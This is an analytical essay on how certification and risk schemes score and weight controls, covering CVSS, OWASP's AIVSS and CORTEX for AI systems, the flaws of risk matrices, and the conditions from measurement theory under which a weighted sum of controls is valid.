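Bowles (2003), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis*, added that the products can take only 120 of the 1,000 values on the scale, so the scale has large gaps and very different failures share a number. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the priority number in their joint handbook with a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority for action to each combination of the three ratings, with most emphasis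 on severity.

A table like this needs no arithmetic on ranks. The experts who fill it in may still be wrong, but an engineer can look up a combination and argue that its priority is too low, which is much harder to do with a product of three numbers. But a table for eighteen controls would have to cover 262,144 possible results, far too many for a committee to judge one by one. If the committee treated controls in the same class as equal, it would have to judge only the 264 combinations of gap counts, and it could skip most of those once it had decided a few borderline cases.

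Adding ranks can make sense if they stand for known multiples. The car safety standard ISO 26262 adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability to set a required safety level. According to Krisper, the ranks are spaced logarithmically, so adding them works like multiplying the underlying quantities. This requires each step to represent about the same multiple on all three scales. The categories must also be clear, and Krisper finds that they are not. One exposure rank covers situations that occur "a few times a year", and the next covers those that occur once a month or more. Moving one rank down can lower the safety level from D to C, which Krisper says halves the development effort.

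### Severity scores for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives software flaws a severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, maintains it. Some organisations use the score to decide whether a system passes. According to FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1, a system fails the payment card industry's standard if any of its flaws scores 4.0 or more, so it can't make up for one bad flaw by having few others.

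In version 3 of CVSS, an analyst described a flaw by choosing one of a few options for each of eight metrics, such as how much access an attacker needs. A complicated equation turned the answers into a score. The maintainers had sorted a sample of real flaws into five levels of severity, set a range of scores for each level and looked for an equation that put the flaws in the right ranges. Critics objected that the specification did not justify the equation. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University thought the system might be doing more harm than good.

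*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested the equation against the judgement of the people who maintain it. Twelve of them compared 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US national database. The researchers used a voting procedure to combine the comparisons into one ranking, then looked for the scores closest to the equation's that fully matched that ranking. The equation's scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Mell and colleagues concluded that people could use the equation without understanding how it works.

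This supports the practical defence. An equation with no principle behind it can reproduce expert judgement well if its designers fit it to that judgement and somebody checks the result. The study does not show that the experts were right about severity, and an error of 0.4 can still move a flaw across a boundary. Few designers of certification scores can point to a comparable check. A scheme owner could make one by asking experts to judge complete sets of ratings without seeing the totals, and comparing their verdicts with the scheme's.

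FIRST nevertheless abandoned the equation in version 4, dated 1 November 2023 (FIRST, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, 2023). The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (FIRST, 2023) describes how FIRST built the replacement. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible descriptions of a flaw into 270 sets and asked experts to compare flaws from different sets. It used the comparisons to rank the sets by severity, then spread them over the available scores. A small adjustment separates flaws within a set, and FIRST intends it to be no larger than the experts' uncertainty about the ranking.

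Version 4 thus starts with ordinal judgements and looks up a score in a table. The gaps between scores depend partly on how many sets FIRST had to fit into each band, so the scores are no better suited to arithmetic than before. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, a version of the system built from decision tables, gives only the severity label. In *CVSS is dead to us*, a 2025 post written after version 4's release, a developer of widely used internet transfer software still complains of ticking a few boxes and "magically" getting a number.

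### Scores for AI agents and AI systems

*LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats to systems based on language models with CVSS 3.1 and with the general risk rating method of OWASP, an open community for software security. Six threats were critical under the OWASP method and none were under CVSS. The arithmetic explains only part of this difference, because the methods also use different factors, such as the attacker's motive in OWASP's and whether a user has to take part in CVSS.

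OWASP has since developed a score for flaws in AI agents, called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026. The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4 score, $C$, and rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy and its access to tools, as 0 for none, 0.5 for partial or 1 for full. With $F$ as the sum of the ten ratings, the score is

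$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[C + (10 - C)\cdot\frac{F}{10}\cdot m\right]\cdot g.$$

Here $m$, normally 0.97, depends on whether attackers already have a way to exploit the flaw. The factor $g$ is 1 if the safeguards against the flaw are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 4.0 to 6.9 is medium.

OWASP warns that the scores are not interval data. It tells users not to average them and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are critical. Yet the formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10, multiplies the difference by a sum of ordinal ratings and adds the result to the CVSS score. These steps make sense only if equal gaps between the numbers represent equal differences in what they measure.

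The number assigned to "partial" can decide the severity label. In one of OWASP's examples, an employee poisons the database that a public relations agent relies on. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, and six features are rated full and three partial, which gives an AIVSS score of 8.9 (high). If "partial" counted as 0.6, the score would be 9.0 (critical). In another example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal, and the score is 7.1 (high). If "partial" counted as 0.3, it would be 6.9 (medium). OWASP considers even small differences across a boundary meaningful, but in both examples, changing the value of "partial" moves the score across a boundary with no change in the flaw or the agent.

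The values for safeguards matter even more. No score can exceed 10, and strong safeguards multiply a flaw's score by 0.67, so a flaw with strong safeguards can score at most 6.7 and can never be rated high, however severe it is. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that it will adjust as organisations report results. At 0.70, the worst flaws would be rated high. The scores can affect more than the order of repairs, because OWASP also suggests that a committee use them, along with its own judgement, to decide how much review an agent needs before release.

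Version 0.5, an earlier version of OWASP's formula, averages the CVSS score and the sum of the agent's features. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, used it to score a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 in an agent with a sum of 5. The result was only 6.7, so accounting for the agent's extra powers made the flaw look less serious. Version 0.8 would give 9.4 for the same inputs, although the list of features has changed slightly. The new formula is more sensible because an agent's powers can only raise the score, but the difference of 2.7 points comes almost entirely from the choice of formula.

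CORTEX, a risk score for AI systems, includes both a product of ranks and a weighted sum. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, rank 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities from 0 to 5 for likelihood, $L$, and for impact, $I$. They base likelihood on how often each group appears in a database of more than 1,200 AI incidents. The two ranks give a severity of

$$U = 1 - e^{-3LI/25},$$

which has a weight of 35% in the final score. The other 65% goes to five ratings of the system and its setting, such as the sensitivity of its use and the risk that remains after safeguards.

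For a general-purpose chatbot, the default values of those five ratings add 0.438 to every score. The highest possible score is then 0.770, but the critical tier starts at 0.85, so no vulnerability of the chatbot can be critical. None can fall into the lowest tier, which covers scores below 0.30, because even a vulnerability with zero likelihood scores 0.438.

Muhammad and colleagues' curve dampens the most serious combinations, although they say it amplifies them. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 5 adds 0.157 to the final score, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds 0.014.

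The zero on the likelihood scale causes the same problem here as in the risk priority number. The database has only three incidents of "feedback loop abuse", in which a system learns from manipulated or self-reinforcing feedback, so the vulnerability gets a likelihood rank of 0. This cancels its impact rank of 4 and leaves it in the low tier with a score of 0.438. If the six likelihood ranks ran from 1 to 6, with the curve rescaled to match, it would score 0.553 and move to the moderate tier.

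CORTEX also includes a simulation to show how uncertain the scores are. It varies likelihood and impact by up to 10% and the other ratings by small amounts, and the scores typically move by about 0.01. But the likelihood of feedback loop abuse is rated zero, so a percentage change never alters it, and renumbering the ranks changes that risk's score by more than ten times as much.

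## What errors do risk matrices put into the weights?

A scheme owner who weights one control 5 and another 1 usually wants the weights to reflect the harm each control prevents. Owners often judge that harm with a risk matrix, a table with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. The owner picks a band for each, reads the risk level where they meet, and gives the control the weight assigned to that level. Any error in the matrix then carries through the weight into the total score.

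### From a harm to a weight

Several public bodies recommend this kind of rating for AI. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests in a guide to the EU's AI Act that providers rate impact from 1 to 5 and probability from 1 to 3, and multiply the two. In its example, an AI system that helps a company decide whom to promote could leak employees' personal data. AESIA rates the impact 4 and the probability 3, the latter because nobody controls access to the database, so the risk scores 12. The provider accepts a score of at most 4, so it adds access controls until the score falls to that level. AESIA also suggests prioritizing the measures that reduce the most important risks, which comes close to weighting controls by their risk scores.

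Under the threshold in this example, a risk with an impact of 5 is never acceptable, however unlikely the provider makes it, because it always scores at least 5. But, oddly, a risk with an impact of 4 becomes acceptable once its probability falls to the lowest band.

In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) has officials rate the likelihood and consequence of each category of risk and look up the result in a matrix. Non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which include the departments, must carry out the assessment for any AI use that falls under the government's AI policy, according to Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) defines risk as likelihood times impact and illustrates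 it with a four-by-four matrix.

None of these guides sets weights for a certificate. The scheme owner has to set them, and can do so without a matrix. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, bases its weights directly on a judgement of how important each criterion is for managing risk. A matrix looks more disciplined because a reader can see the likelihood and severity behind each level.

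### Three risks and three weights

Suppose a company's AI agent pays its invoices. The scheme owner divides likelihood into five bands of 20 percentage points each. It also divides losses into five bands: 1 is under $10,000, 2 is up to $100,000, 3 is up to $1 million, 4 is up to $10 million, and 5 is anything above that. The score is the likelihood band number multiplied by the loss band number.

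The owner converts risk scores into levels using the grades of the HSC Business Services Organisation (2026), part of Northern Ireland's health service. Scores of 1 to 3 are low, 4 to 6 moderate, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. In the invented scheme with 18 controls, a control against an extreme risk is critical and gets a weight of 5. A control against a high risk gets 3, and all others get 1.

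| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Score | Grade | Weight of its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 39% | $9 million | $3,510,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | High | 3 |
| Outage | 81% | $110,000 | $89,100 | 5 × 3 = 15 | Extreme | 5 |
| Data leak | 21% | $1.1 million | $231,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | High | 3 |

Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. The fraud's expected loss is 39 times the outage's, but the outage has the higher score and grade, so the matrix ranks the two risks in the wrong order. The fraud and the data leak have the same score, although the fraud's expected loss is 15 times as large. This second error is called range compression.

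Suppose two applicants each lack four low controls. The first also lacks the control against fraud, a check on large payments. It loses seven points in total, scores 33 out of 40 (82.5%), and passes. The second has the payment check but lacks the control against outages, a backup system. It loses nine points, scores 77.5%, and fails. If each control would have removed all of its risk, the scheme certifies the applicant with $3.5 million of expected loss and refuses the one with $89,100.

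Range compression distorts what applicants choose to fix. An applicant that lacks the payment check, the control against data leaks and three low controls scores 77.5%. Adding either the payment check or the leak control, both rated high, raises the score to 85%. If the leak control is cheaper, the applicant has an incentive to add it and leave the fraud risk open.

These risks lie near the edges of their bands, so they exaggerate the size of the error, but the matrix would still put typical risks from the two cells in the wrong order. A risk in the middle of the fraud's cell has a 30% chance of a loss of about $3.2 million, an expected loss of $950,000. In the middle of the outage's cell, the expected loss is about $285,000. (These figures use the geometric middle of the loss bands, which suits bands that grow tenfold.) The order is wrong because the matrix mixes linear and logarithmic scales,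 which Krisper lists among the faults of risk matrices. Moving up one loss band multiplies the typical loss by ten and adds one to the loss score. Moving from the second likelihood band to the fifth only triples the chance, but it adds three to the likelihood score.

The result doesn't depend much on treating risk as expected loss either. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that risk also depends on how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, which neither axis of a matrix measures. In one of Wall's examples, the pain of a loss grows with its size to the power of 0.7, so a loss ten times as large hurts only about five times as much. Even by this measure, the fraud is about ten times as bad as the outage.

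Official matrices can produce the same kind of error. Krisper retells an example from Cox in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, both would arguably count as frequent, but the small spills would rate as a medium risk and the large one as high, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

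### Cox's three rules

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined whether careful design can prevent such errors. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the argument step by step. Cox assumes that risk equals likelihood times severity, and that both scales are continuous and start at zero. He then proposes three rules that any sensible matrix should obey, with red as the top risk level and green as the bottom one.

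*Weak consistency* requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. It places no condition on the levels in between, but it still limits how the cells can be coloured.

A red cell can't share an edge with a green one. With likelihood $p$ and severity $s$, all risks of size $n$ lie on the curve $ps = n$, which slopes downwards because a less likely event must be more severe to be equally risky. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so a curve through the middle of a shared edge cuts across both cells. Some green risks are then larger than $n$ and some red risks are smaller.

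The bottom row and the left-hand column also cannot contain a red cell. Each cell there extends down to zero likelihood or zero severity, so it includes risks close to zero, which are smaller than many risks in the green corner.

EDPS's matrix breaks this second restriction because it has a "very high" cell in its bottom row, for events that are unlikely but very significant. EDPS gives no numerical bands, but suppose the bands divide each scale evenly from 0 to 1. An event with a likelihood of 0.01 and a severity of 0.8 would then be rated very high, although its risk is 0.008. An event with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.2 would be rated low, although its risk is 0.14, more than 17 times as large. Grave harms to people's rights should arguably be rated very high however unlikely they are, but that would contradict EDPS's own definition of risk as likelihood times impact.

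*Betweenness* prevents sudden jumps. A risk that moves from a green cell to a red one as its likelihood and severity both gradually rise must pass through a cell of an intermediate colour on the way. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours, and a two-by-two matrix can't satisfy the rule.

*Consistent colouring* starts from the idea that equal risks should have equal ratings. No matrix can fully achieve this, because curves of equal risk never follow the edges of the cells. Cox therefore applies the rule only to the extreme ratings, red and green. A cell must be red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell, and the reverse holds for green. Other cells get an intermediate colour.

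Together, the rules force the whole left-hand column and bottom row to be green, and rule out red in the second column and second row. With three colours and equal bands, only one three-by-three matrix is possible, with a single red cell in the top right corner, and only one four-by-four matrix:

| Likelihood | Lowest severity | Second | Third | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
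| Third | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Second | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Lowest | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Copying this table into a certification scheme would be a mistake. Every risk in the lowest likelihood band is green, however severe, and in a four-by-four matrix with equal bands, that includes a 24% chance of the worst possible outcome. Five-by-five matrices have two valid colourings, and in the one Krisper prints, even a 39% chance of the worst outcome is low. A scheme owner who followed the rules would give the smallest weight to controls against unlikely disasters, which are among the harms that buyers of AI systems most want a certificate to cover.

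The theorem is better read as an argument against wide, equal bands that start at zero. If the lowest likelihood band started at one in a million, its risks could no longer be arbitrarily close to zero, and the proof that its row can't contain red cells would fail.

### How often is the order right?

Cox also found that a typical matrix can "correctly and unambiguously" compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. This percentage depends on how the hazards are distributed. It counts only pairs that the matrix is certain to order correctly, and many other pairs will also be in the right order.

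In a two-by-two matrix, ties are a much bigger problem than wrong orders when hazards are random. Suppose likelihood and severity are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the matrix has one high cell, two medium cells and one low cell. Only 12.5% of random pairs combine a high and a low risk, which the matrix always orders correctly. Another 37.5% have the same level, so the user can't rank them. The remaining half pair a medium risk with a high or low one, and the matrix orders about nine in ten of these correctly. In total, 58% of pairs are right, 5% are wrong and the rest are tied.

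The errors get worse if severe events tend to be rare and frequent events mild. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's example, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. With a constant of 0.75 and the same two-by-two matrix, every risk rated low has a size between 0.125 and 0.141, and every risk rated medium is smaller than 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of a low and a medium risk the wrong way round. Tossing a coin would do better, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

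That example needs an exact straight-line relationship as well as a negative correlation. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the levels in their matrix still agreed with the calculated risks. They could produce a wrong order only by generating extra data from a curve fitted to the real figures. The test was fairly weak, because the data contained hardly any risks above the lowest level. But range compression was easy to find, because risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000.

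Likelihood and loss are probably somewhat negatively correlated for AI failures too, since providers have most reason to act on failures that are both frequent and serious. Judging by the blood data, this correlation alone won't make a matrix worse than chance. A scheme owner who has rough figures for likelihood and loss can check a matrix by multiplying the two for each failure and comparing the resulting ranking with the matrix's.

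### Design choices that change the ranking

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied how petroleum engineers use risk matrices. According to a trade journal summary, JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), they found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices and dropped the 120 published before 2000. Of the rest, 68 both recommended matrices as best practice and contained one. Removing repeated examples left 30 papers. Most of these had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

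Five of the 30 papers gave worse risks lower scores, and the other 25 gave them higher scores. This choice can reverse a ranking. Compare a risk in the lowest likelihood band and highest severity band with a risk in the middle of both. If 5 is the worst score, the first risk gets 1 × 5 = 5 and the second gets 3 × 3 = 9, so the second is more urgent. If 1 is the worst score, the products are still 5 and 9, but the first risk is more urgent because lower numbers are worse. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from Bratvold in which reversing the scale changed whether "severe losses" or preventing a blowout had priority.

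The three researchers also varied the width of the bands. This changed the ranking of risks, except when higher consequence scores meant worse consequences. Scores usually work that way, but the result concerns one set of risks and doesn't make the choice of bands safe in general. In the invoice example, moving the boundary between the third and fourth loss bands from $1 million to $1.2 million would reduce the data leak's score from 8 to 6 and its control's weight from 3 to 1.

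The end bands cause further errors because they have no limit. JPT gives the example of a matrix whose top category starts at $20 million, which treats a $20 million loss like one of $50 billion, about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

Some matrices already contain weights. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix with likelihood scores from 1 to 5 and consequence scores from 1 to 4. Each cell's number is 0.4 times the likelihood score plus 0.6 times the consequence score (Wall describes a product, but the printed numbers are sums). Wall found no justification for these weights, so a certifier who took control weights from this table would be adopting an unexplained view of how much likelihood matters.

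Differences between assessors add to the variation. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which describes the European Food Safety Authority's approach, cites a 2013 study by Bull and Watt in which different people reached vastly different ratings with risk matrices. If two people on a scheme's committee would put the same harm in different cells, the control's weight depends on which of them rates the harm.

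Krisper's 2021 review lists 24 such problems. Four arise in choosing the factors, eight in rating them, four in combining the ratings (including arithmetic on ordinal numbers), six in ranking the results and two in making the final decision. The count is a little high because some problems appear twice. Ignoring correlations, for example, is listed under both choosing and combining factors. Krisper also concedes that some problems, such as overlooking an important factor or waiting years to learn whether a rating was right, affect fully quantitative methods too.

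Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could not find a published study showing that matrices improve decisions about risk. Such a study would be hard to carry out because, as Krisper notes, the people who rated a risk have often left before anyone learns whether they were right.

### Logarithmic bands

The most useful repair is to make the bands on both axes grow by the same factor. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example with tenfold bands, where one likelihood band runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year and one severity band from 1 to 10 deaths and weighted injuries. The scheme owner should then add the scores instead of multiplying them, as the car safety standard ISO 26262 does with its logarithmic ranks.

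The next table applies several designs to the invoice agent's risks. When each likelihood band spans a factor of ten and the top band runs from 10% to 100%, all three risks get the highest likelihood score.

| Design | Fraud | Outage | Data leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual expected loss | $3,510,000 | $89,100 | $231,000 |
| Original bands, scores multiplied | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Original bands, middle values multiplied | $950,000 | $285,000 | $950,000 |
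| Tenfold bands on both axes, scores multiplied | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Tenfold bands on both axes, scores added | 9 | 8 | 9 |

All three alternatives put the fraud and the data leak above the outage, so they correct this ranking error, but none separates the fraud from the leak. If the scheme owner keeps the health service's grades and multiplies scores on tenfold bands, all three risks become extreme and their controls all get a weight of 5, so one weight covers a 39-fold difference.

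Multiplying also undervalues rare disasters. A risk with a likelihood score of 1 and a severity score of 5 gets 5, while a risk with scores of 2 and 3 gets 6, even though the first is typically ten times as large when each band covers a tenfold range. Adding the scores gives 6 and 5, which ranks the two risks correctly.

With tenfold bands and added scores, a smaller risk can rank above a larger one only if their scores differ by one point, and the larger risk is then at most ten times the smaller. Two risks with the same score can differ by up to a factor of 100. Neither limit holds for the open-ended bands at the top and bottom. Logarithmic bands therefore limit ranking errors but still leave a lot of range compression, and they don't reduce disagreement between assessors.

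Narrower bands would reduce the compression, but *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* warns that extra levels can make the result less accurate, or lower confidence in it, if data are scarce. This limits how narrow the bands can be for AI, where a committee may have no good way to tell a 2% chance of a failure from a 5% chance.

A more ambitious fix comes from weather forecasting. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) bases warning levels on probability forecasts of a hazard's severity and includes a method for scoring the warnings afterwards. The scoring could reveal systematic errors that a committee would not notice by itself. Weather services can use this method because they can repeatedly check their forecasts against events, but few certification schemes have enough recorded failures to do the same.

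### Layout, labels and readers

Better wording can reduce disagreement between assessors, but the cell they agree on may still have the wrong weight. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* recommends putting bands in a clear order and giving each one a distinct heading and a description.

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments on how people read a finished matrix, with 2,699 participants in Britain. Participants answered 18 questions about flood risks, such as which of two risks a local government had reduced more. The likelihood bands increased roughly fivefold at each step, as in the UK's National Risk Register.

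In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and people who read a short paragraph of text averaged 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only people who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did significantly better than those who read the text, and they averaged just 7.75.

In the second experiment, some participants saw bands numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, as usual, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show how fast the quantities grow. The average score was 7.61 with the usual numbers and 10.39 with the new ones. The improvement remained when the researchers left out the questions whose answers participants could read straight off the new labels. Moving the explanations from a separate key onto the axes made no clear difference overall.

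The new labels also helped readers of plain text, so the numbers, rather than the grid, provide much of the benefit. Even with the new labels, participants got more than 40% of the questions wrong. Most had little experience with risk matrices, so the results may not carry over to professional assessors.

Labels like these correct a reader's false impression that each step is equally large. They don't change which cell a risk falls into, so they don't remove ranking errors or range compression. They could still help a committee set weights, because its members would be less likely to treat a step from 3 to 4 as small if the labels read 25 and 125.

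### Matrices as an aid to discussion

Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices on the grounds that they keep a workshop on track, focus decision-makers on the largest risks and prompt discussion that can be worth more than the rating itself. Talbot accepts most of Cox's findings but objects that Cox studied poorly defined matrices in isolation from the knowledge that people bring to them. An experienced team would probably notice if a matrix rated the outage above the fraud, and would overrule it.

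Cox similarly recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them. Vatanpour and colleagues also want matrices to inform decisions but not determine them. Matrices used this way still contain the errors, but people have a chance to catch them before they do harm.

A scheme owner gives up that protection by turning the levels into fixed weights, because the assessor who later adds up an applicant's points doesn't see the likelihoods and losses behind them and has no authority to overrule a weight that looks wrong. Weights of 5, 3 and 1 also assume that some number of low risks equals a medium one. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard on risk assessment that warns users can't add up the risks in a matrix, because the matrix doesn't establish that equivalence.

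## When is a weighted sum of controls a valid measure?

A weighted sum needs to specify how many low items equal one higher item, which a risk matrix leaves open. The economist Gerard Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), and the psychologist Duncan Luce with the statistician John Tukey, in a 1964 paper, independently found conditions under which people's judgements contain such equivalences. Under these conditions, adding one number per feature reproduces a person's comparisons of whole options. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa brought the theory into practice in their 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

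In a certification scheme, the options are applicants and the features are their ratings. One applicant is "better" than another if the scheme owner judges that its controls protect buyers better. The theory takes these comparisons as given and concerns whether any ratings and weights could reproduce them.

### From comparisons to a sum

Any score, additive or not, requires the owner's comparisons to be *complete* and *transitive*. Complete means that for any two sets of ratings, the owner can say which is better or that they are equally good. Transitive means that if good testing beats good logging, and good logging beats good access control, then good testing must beat good access control. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate, and hot chocolate to tea. No three numbers can represent these preferences.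 A committee that votes by majority can have circular preferences like these even if each member's own ranking is consistent.

A sum also requires *mutual preferential independence*. Take any group of controls $I$, and compare two applicants that differ only on those controls and have the same ratings $z$ on all the others. The owner's preference must stay the same whatever those shared ratings are:

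$$(r_I, z) \succeq (s_I, z) \;\Rightarrow\; (r_I, z') \succeq (s_I, z') \quad \text{for every } z'.$$

Suppose provider X logs its AI system's activity but has no filter on the inputs, and provider Y has the filter but no logs. If both employ people who review logs, the owner may prefer X, because reviewers can catch attacks that a filter would miss. If neither employs reviewers, the owner will prefer Y, because nobody reads X's logs. No set of weights can reproduce both preferences, because the first requires logs to have a larger weight than the filter and the second requires the opposite.

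None of these controls ever makes a provider worse, but that isn't enough to make a weighted sum valid. The ranking of providers that differ only in some controls must also not depend on the controls they share. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (Bouyssou and Pirlot) calls this condition weak independence when it is limited to single criteria, and notes that weak independence does not imply the full condition. Even weak independence can fail, as it does for diners whose choice of wine depends on the dish because they prefer red with beef and white with fish.

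The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to watch for people who won't compare two criteria because "it depends" on a third. A scheme owner who gets this answer when asking people to compare logs and filters should change the list of controls before discussing weights.

The remaining conditions are more technical and are easiest to see in how the theory builds a scale. A panel compares providers that do either basic or full testing before release and whose filters cover different shares of their traffic. It judges full testing with 20% coverage to be as good as basic testing with 35%, and full testing with 35% coverage to be as good as basic testing with 60%. Raising coverage from 20 to 35% is therefore worth as much as moving from basic to full testing, and so is raising it from 35 to 60%. The panel's comparisons thus establish two equal steps on the coverage scale, although it never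 rated coverage directly.

This procedure works only if the panel can always find a coverage level that exactly balances the difference in testing, a condition called *solvability*. It fails if no amount of coverage could make up for weak testing. The *Archimedean* condition requires that enough small improvements together outweigh any large one, so no improvement can be infinitely more valuable than another.

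If at least three criteria matter, independence and these technical conditions guarantee that a valid sum exists. With only two criteria, the trade-offs must also pass a consistency test, in which three judgements of equality must imply a fourth.

Most certification schemes don't meet the technical conditions. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, points out that requiring solvability for every criterion rules out applications in which some criteria have only discrete levels. A control that is either met or unmet has two levels, so an owner can seldom find the exact balance that solvability requires. Without solvability, independence is still necessary for a weighted sum but no longer guarantees one. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg constructed an ordering of the subsets of five items that satisfies independence but that no weights can reproduce.

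Even when weights exist, a limited number of comparisons may not determine them. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate this with five rods, compared singly and in a few pairs laid end to end. Lengths of 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit all the comparisons, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. But in a comparison that nobody has made, the second and third rods together are as long as the first and fourth under the first set of lengths, and longer under the second. Similarly, a panel's judgements of some applicants may fit several sets of weights that lead to different decisions on the next applicant.

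### When differences in the total mean something

A sum that ranks applicants correctly may still not show how much better one is than another. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, present this point through an argument between themselves about a US Air Force study that scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes. Smith thought mutual preferential independence was enough to justify the study's sum. Dyer replied that the sum required stronger assumptions because the analysts had rated each attribute separately, without asking what people would give up on another attribute to improve it.

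Certification schemes also rate each requirement separately, so they need the same assumptions. One is that the better of two options is also the bigger improvement over any worse starting point. The more demanding one, *difference independence*, is that an improvement on one control is worth the same whatever the ratings on the others. For example, extending a filter from half the traffic to all of it must be as large an improvement for a provider that tests its model before release as for one that doesn't.

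In Smith and Dyer's health example of a failure, a person values a life as its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times a factor for consumption. Trade-offs between any two of these don't depend on the third, so preferential independence holds, and an analyst could get a correct sum by adding the logarithms of the three factors. But if the analyst asks which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, the person will naturally answer 0.6. The sum ranks lives correctly only if the answer is 0.447, which nobody would reach without working through trade-offs against years of life.

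The wrong halfway point can put options in the wrong order. By the person's own formula, 18 years at a quality of 0.5 are worth 50% more than two years in perfect health with the same consumption. But if the analyst rates quality and length separately, on scales that run from 0.2 to 1.0 and from 0 to 50 years, and gives them equal weights, the shorter life scores higher, 1.2 to 0.975.

Smith and Dyer know of only one application that used the careful trade-off method, and they doubt that its respondents thought about trade-offs. They advise practitioners to ask whether trade-offs between two attributes depend on the other attributes, and whether the value of improving one attribute depends on the others.

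If the answer to both questions is no, differences in the total are meaningful. Dyer and Sarin (1979) showed in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* that such comparisons of improvements put the total on an interval scale. An applicant with 80% is still not twice as safe as one with 40%, because a score of zero means the applicant has none of the listed controls, which isn't the same as having no protection.

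Some economists reject the idea of comparing improvements. Smith and Dyer quote Mark Machina, who, if asked to make such a comparison, would ask what the question meant. A scheme owner can answer him better than most people can, because an improvement in a control can mean a reduction in the expected number of harmful events per year. The scores must then reflect how controls actually reduce harm, even if the panel finds other scores more natural.

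### Weights as exchange rates

A weight sets the trade-off rate between two scales, so it depends on their endpoints. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* states that weights must be proportional to the relative value of one-unit changes in the ratings.

This differs from importance in the ordinary sense. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British government's Green Book on appraising public spending, gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, it should have a small weight because it hardly distinguishes the cars. Under the Green Book, simple scoring and weighting is not an acceptable substitute for this kind of analysis.

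The recommended method is *swing weighting*. The panel imagines a provider at the bottom of every scale and chooses the one control it would most like to move to the top. That swing gets 100 points, and the panel rates every other swing against it. Here is an invented example with three controls:

| Control | Bottom of the scale | Top of the scale | Value of the swing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
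| Testing before release | Spot checks | Full set of tests | 100 | 50% |
| Access control | Shared passwords | Individual logins with a second factor | 80 | 40% |
| Logging | 80% of sessions | All sessions | 20 | 10% |

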